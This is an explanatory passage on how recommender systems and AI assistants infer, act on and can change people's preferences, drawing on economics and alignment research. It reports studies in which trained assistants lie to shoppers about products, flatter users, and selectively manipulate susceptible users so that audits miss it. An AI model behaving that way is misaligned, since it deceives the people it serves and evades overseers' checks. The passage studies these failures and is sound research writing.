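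Averaging the sources is much less helpful. For the healthy snack, the advance choices give 0, the choices on the day give −1.39 and the imagined survey gives +0.85. Their average is −0.18, but it depends as much on the decision to weight them equally as the pooled estimate did on the mix of choices.

A program can instead assign a probability to each of several explanations, as Evans and colleagues' program does. New evidence then shifts the probabilities towards explanations that predict it better. But if two explanations predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probability. If the designer initially considers temptation twice as likely as excessive planning to explain Norah's reversal, and the two explanations make the same predictions, the program will still consider temptation twice as likely however many of her snack choices it observes.

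## Systems that act on shifting preferences and can change them

A program that has estimated what someone wants usually acts on the estimate, for example by picking her next video or filling her grocery order. If it learned from the wrong choices, it gives her more of the wrong thing, and her reaction becomes new data. Its actions may also change what she wants.

### Two systems sharing one user

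In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, assuming she loves them. She may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform aims only to make its users better off, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour and not from pursuing advertising money.

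The model divides the user into two systems. A deliberate system decides whether to open the app. While it is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also takes up time she could have spent on something else, which is worth W. After each item, the deliberate system is still interested with probability q. An impulsive system reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item makes her continue to the next one, whatever the deliberate system prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

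On average, the deliberate system wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive system adds another p/(1 − p). A visit is therefore worth

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

to the deliberate system. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Total items | Value to the deliberate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
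| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

As p rises, she spends more time on the platform and gets less out of it. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so the deliberate system stops opening the app and her time on it falls to zero. A platform that maximises time spent will push p up to that point, where her visits are worth nothing to her. In its data, engagement will climb steadily until she suddenly quits.

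The platform can't tell from the length of her visits that anything is wrong. If better content raised q from 0.8 to 8/9 while p stayed at 0, she would also see nine items instead of five, but the visit would be worth 18 to her, not 6.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because gripping items may also be better. If v = 3 + p, the deliberate system does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth about 11.5. The platform that maximises time would still raise p to about 0.94, where a visit is again worth zero.

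Time spent and value gained can diverge even without an impulsive system. If each short instructional video is worth 3 and answers her question half the time, she watches two on average and gains 4. If the platform instead offers a drawn-out series worth only 1.2 per episode, with q at 0.9, she watches ten episodes on average and gains 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising time gives users less value than they could have had, the content that maximises time must either be more moreish than the best content or hold their interest for longer while offering less per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising time works well.

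To help find out which situation it is in, a platform could survey people about how long they had meant to stay. Someone who wanted five items and saw nine had four extra, which implies a p of 0.8. The platform could also check whether people are less satisfied after long visits. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls with the length of a visit if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. Minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, though, because regretted time is zero for people who never open the app.

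Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the deliberate system's preferences are the user's actual ones, which amounts to adopting the long-run criterion. Their model doesn't establish that this system is right. Bernheim's remark that the planner and the doer could equally be spouses applies here too. If each extra item gave the user a moment's pleasure worth more than W, the longer visits in the table would be better.

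### People who limit their own phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how far people's phone use exceeds what they would choose in advance. They used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

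In an experiment, a randomly chosen group of participants could set daily time limits for each app on their phones. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't override them immediately. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limit-setting tool reduced use of six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

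Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Social media use therefore seems to be partly a habit, so using an app more today makes people want it more tomorrow.

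The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day, but this understates how much use people would prefer to avoid, because lower use would also weaken the habit over time. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%.

The 22-minute estimate comes from a randomised comparison, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants volunteered at the beginning of the coronavirus pandemic and were not typical of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

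These participants are less likely to have set limits by mistake than the people in the gym experiment were to have mistakenly taken up contracts to exercise less. They could revise their limits for 12 weeks, and those who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. Both treatments brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal. The payments also improved concentration, but the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

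The study defines a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. So the 31% measures a conflict between choices made in advance and choices made on the spot, and it counts as waste only if the advance choices deserve priority. In a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers recommend that policymakers consider ways to help people act on their long-run preferences. Optional limits are a cautious way to do this, since nobody has to set one.

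### Ranking a feed by what users say they want

Social media companies mostly choose what to show by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or linger over. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want what this method selects. The study covered 806 users of Twitter, now called X, over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

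Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets and more tweets that were hostile to one side in politics. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. At least for political content, the tweets that kept people on the site were not the ones they said they wanted.

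Milli and colleagues, who first circulated the study in 2023, then simulated a different feed. For each person, they scored about 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. The feed was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

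Ranking tweets by people's stated preferences thus reduced one problem and may have worsened another. It is uncertain whether the same would happen on a real platform, because the simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had already chosen for engagement. A feed that could draw on millions of tweets might have included civil ones from the other side. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stuck with such a feed or been glad of it later.

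More recent work suggests that platforms must also choose which kinds of engagement to learn from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those people followed. A person's own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in those posts, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. Their correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted from among the same posts was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the figure for Republicans was slightly positive in a replication.

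People usually liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If it still works that way, someone who argues with posts she dislikes will get more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. But the weights on likes and replies determine which of a person's actions count as evidence of what she wants, just as an economist's welfare-relevant domain does.

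### When to ask for feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The rater often judges an answer right after reading it. That works for a poem, but a rater judging advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the model's words influence the guess.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see a table of three products and their features, but the customer can't. She talks to the assistant and then buys one of the three or nothing. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. Otherwise, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If two televisions meet her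 needs, one for $800 and one for $1,000, buying the $1,000 one scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while the customers' scores fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The customer left pleased and would have discovered the truth only at home.

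The proposed remedy is to collect the evaluator's rating later, after a second language model simulates what the customer buys and what she finds when she uses it. With this *hindsight* feedback, ratings and scores rose together, and the assistant told the customer that no television met the requirement. The simulation can get some details wrong as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said. This keeps the assistant from improving its rating by making false promises.

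In most of the experiments, a large language model played both the customer and the evaluator, and the assistants were small models with seven or eight billion parameters. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when the assistant had trained on hindsight. The results are good evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in products that combine ratings with other kinds of training.

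Hindsight deals well with mistakes about facts. The customer wanted 8K resolution before the conversation and still wants it afterwards, so her later rating is better informed, and Bernheim would discount the earlier one for the same reason. Hindsight protects her less if the assistant changes her requirements. An evaluator who has read the whole conversation might be persuaded that resolution doesn't matter much, and then rate the purchase highly even after the wrong television arrives.

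In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that such influence can be selective. They trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

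This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Average approval doesn't reveal the behaviour either, because the manipulated users approve. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't establish what share of real people would be susceptible, but it shows that training on approval can go wrong even when few users are.

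### When the system changes what a person wants

Carroll and colleagues consider systems that can change people's preferences, whereas the failures discussed so far came from misreading preferences people already had. In their model, a person has a *cognitive state* at each step, which includes her beliefs, moods and preferences, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can affect both the world and her next state. If no course of action is best according to every reward function she might come to have, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which of those functions to use to evaluate the system.

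In their main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or leave him alone at each step. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates being shown another at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original preferences. Suppose there are three steps and leaving him alone counts as 0.

If Bob's current self evaluates each step, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. That beats the score of 0 for leaving him alone, so the system should convert him. If his final self evaluates all three steps, conversion scores 300 and would be worthwhile even with a single step. If his initial self evaluates them, conversion scores −300, so the system should leave him alone.

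Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The table gives the verdict of each for a Bob who doesn't yet believe in conspiracies.

| Whose evaluation counts | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His current self at each step | Yes | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| His final self | Yes | Justifies any influence that succeeds |
| His initial self | No | Can lock in his early values, or push him into a life he comes to hate |
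| The selves he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping him develop better values than he would have alone |
| His current self, with all influence forbidden | No | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| His current self, looking only one step ahead | No | Misses later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to justify the choice |
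| Every possible self, each compared with inaction | No | A single dissenting self can block anything useful |

Deferring to the initial self looks safest in Bob's case only because he starts out sceptical. If he already believed in conspiracy theories, the same rule would make the system keep showing them to him, and convert him back if he ever stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

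Satisfying a person's initial preferences can even require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a would-be poet. In their version, Derek would come to hate being a poet if he became one. His initial values still imply that an assistant should persuade him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though he would be unhappy at every later step.

Making the system short-sighted prevents some harmful influence but not all. It protects Bob, because converting him brings a net gain only from the third step, so a short-sighted system has no reason to do it. But a short-sighted system may still choose clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline is worth 10 to a reader now but makes her distrust the site, so that each later headline is worth 2, while honest headlines are worth 6 every time. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait. Over three steps, clickbait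 yields 14 and honest headlines yield 18, so a system that looks that far ahead picks the honest ones. A system with a longer horizon can thus take some harms of influence into account, but it also has time to influence people in other ways and gain from doing so.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan qualifies only if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. The system then picks a qualifying plan that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Tutoring would qualify if the pupil's present and future selves all valued the lessons. Like P*, the rule compares options only when no self disagrees, and for Bob it permits only inaction.

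The rule also relies on knowing what inaction means. Switching off an assistant that someone has used every day for years is a large change, so it is hardly a neutral baseline. It also gives a veto to every self the person could become, including selves that only deception could produce. Excluding those selves would require a theory of legitimate influence, which the rule was meant to avoid needing.

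The model can't supply that theory. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story that reverses people's intuitions, in which the system plays Bob operas that he finds unbearable at first and later loves. Many people would think this influence had done him good. Weights of the kind Pettigrew proposes wouldn't solve the problem alone, because they set how much a future self should count, but here the system determines which future self there will be.

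The rules matter in practice because existing training methods approximate some of them. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system that maximises engagement over time roughly follows the current self at each step, since each click reflects the user's state when she clicks. Rating a chatbot's answer after reading it is closer to following the final self, because the answer has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues see flattery by chatbots as one result of this kind of rating. They don't conclude that designers should give up, since people manage to help friends whose values are changing without an agreed theory of how to do so.

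### Norms instead of preferences

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people value, including their reasons. A person may care about honesty and kindness without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. The standard theory of rational choice also sets no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so it doesn't rule out satisfying a preference that a system has just created. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

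The proposal has the advantage that nobody would have to decide whether Bob's sceptical or his believing self has the better claim. We expect a librarian to help a reader find what he asks for, not to change him into someone easier to serve, and a system bound by that norm would not try to change Bob. The norm would also rule out the shopping assistant's lie about the televisions, whatever rating the customer later gave.

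Someone who wants to keep preferences as the target can reply that the negotiators must draw on their own preferences, which also conflict. If the residents of the German town with the hypermarket negotiated a standard for shopping assistants, the standard could depend on whether they were thinking as voters or as shoppers. Negotiation lets people argue and hear each other's reasons, but it doesn't settle which of their judgments to follow.

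Norms also leave many decisions open. An assistant that is honest, discreet and respectful still has to bring Norah one snack or the other. A lawyer's duties include following the client's instructions, so even the norms of a role can depend on what the client wants. It is therefore easier to combine the two approaches than to choose between them. Norms can forbid certain ways of influencing a person, and within those bounds the assistant can try to give her what she prefers. This suggests that the alternative proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changes an assistant's everyday choices less than it changes what the assistant may do to the person it serves. It doesn't refute their objection to treating preferences as the foundation.

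### Assistants that remember and buy

When a person's choices conflict, an assistant that remembers her past requests and spends her money has to follow one and overrule another. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who wants to eat better and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her fast food. However developers build the assistant, they in effect adopt one of the criteria that economists and philosophers have debated for deciding which choices should count.

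| Design | Response to Alice's new request | Criterion it adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces standing instructions | Refuses | The advance choice, as under the long-run criterion |
| Follows the latest instruction | Orders the food | The choice on the spot |
| Predicts from her purchase history | Orders what she has usually bought in the past | The ranking that best fits all her choices |
| Acts alone only where her instructions have never conflicted | Asks her, or does nothing | P* |
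| Asks which past choices she would want to repeat | Depends on her answer | Confirmed choices |
| Maximises her satisfaction afterwards | May order the food and soothe her worries about health | The final self |

The last design is the most worrying because Alice may truly end up satisfied, even though her earlier self would have been horrified. An assistant that reassures her can get better ratings than one that keeps nagging her about vegetables, and nothing she says afterwards will reveal a problem.

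An assistant with a long memory can also keep acting on values a person has given up. Suppose Norah ordered pork 200 times before she came to oppose animal suffering, and has ordered the vegetarian roast 20 times since. If her assistant has records of all these orders and counts them equally, 91% of them favour pork. Its developer could give recent orders more weight, but then the assistant would also treat a fortnight of fast food during a stressful month as a change of values. The dates alone don't show whether someone's values have changed or she has only lapsed, so the assistant would do better to ask.

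An assistant's choice matters more when it buys on a customer's behalf, because it picks a single item. A developer can restore some choice by letting the customer change the order on delivery, as the grocery stores in Chicago and Los Angeles did. Her choice at delivery then determines what she gets. Alternatively, the customer could decide in advance which orders she will be unable to change, as the participants with phone limits did.

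How the developer measures success also matters. If the measure is how rarely customers return purchases, an assistant can do well either by buying a good kettle or by persuading the customer that a bad one is normal. Liang and colleagues' measure is harder to cheat because it compares the purchase with a requirement the customer had before the conversation began. A developer could do the same by asking customers what they need before the assistant says anything, then checking the purchase against their answers.
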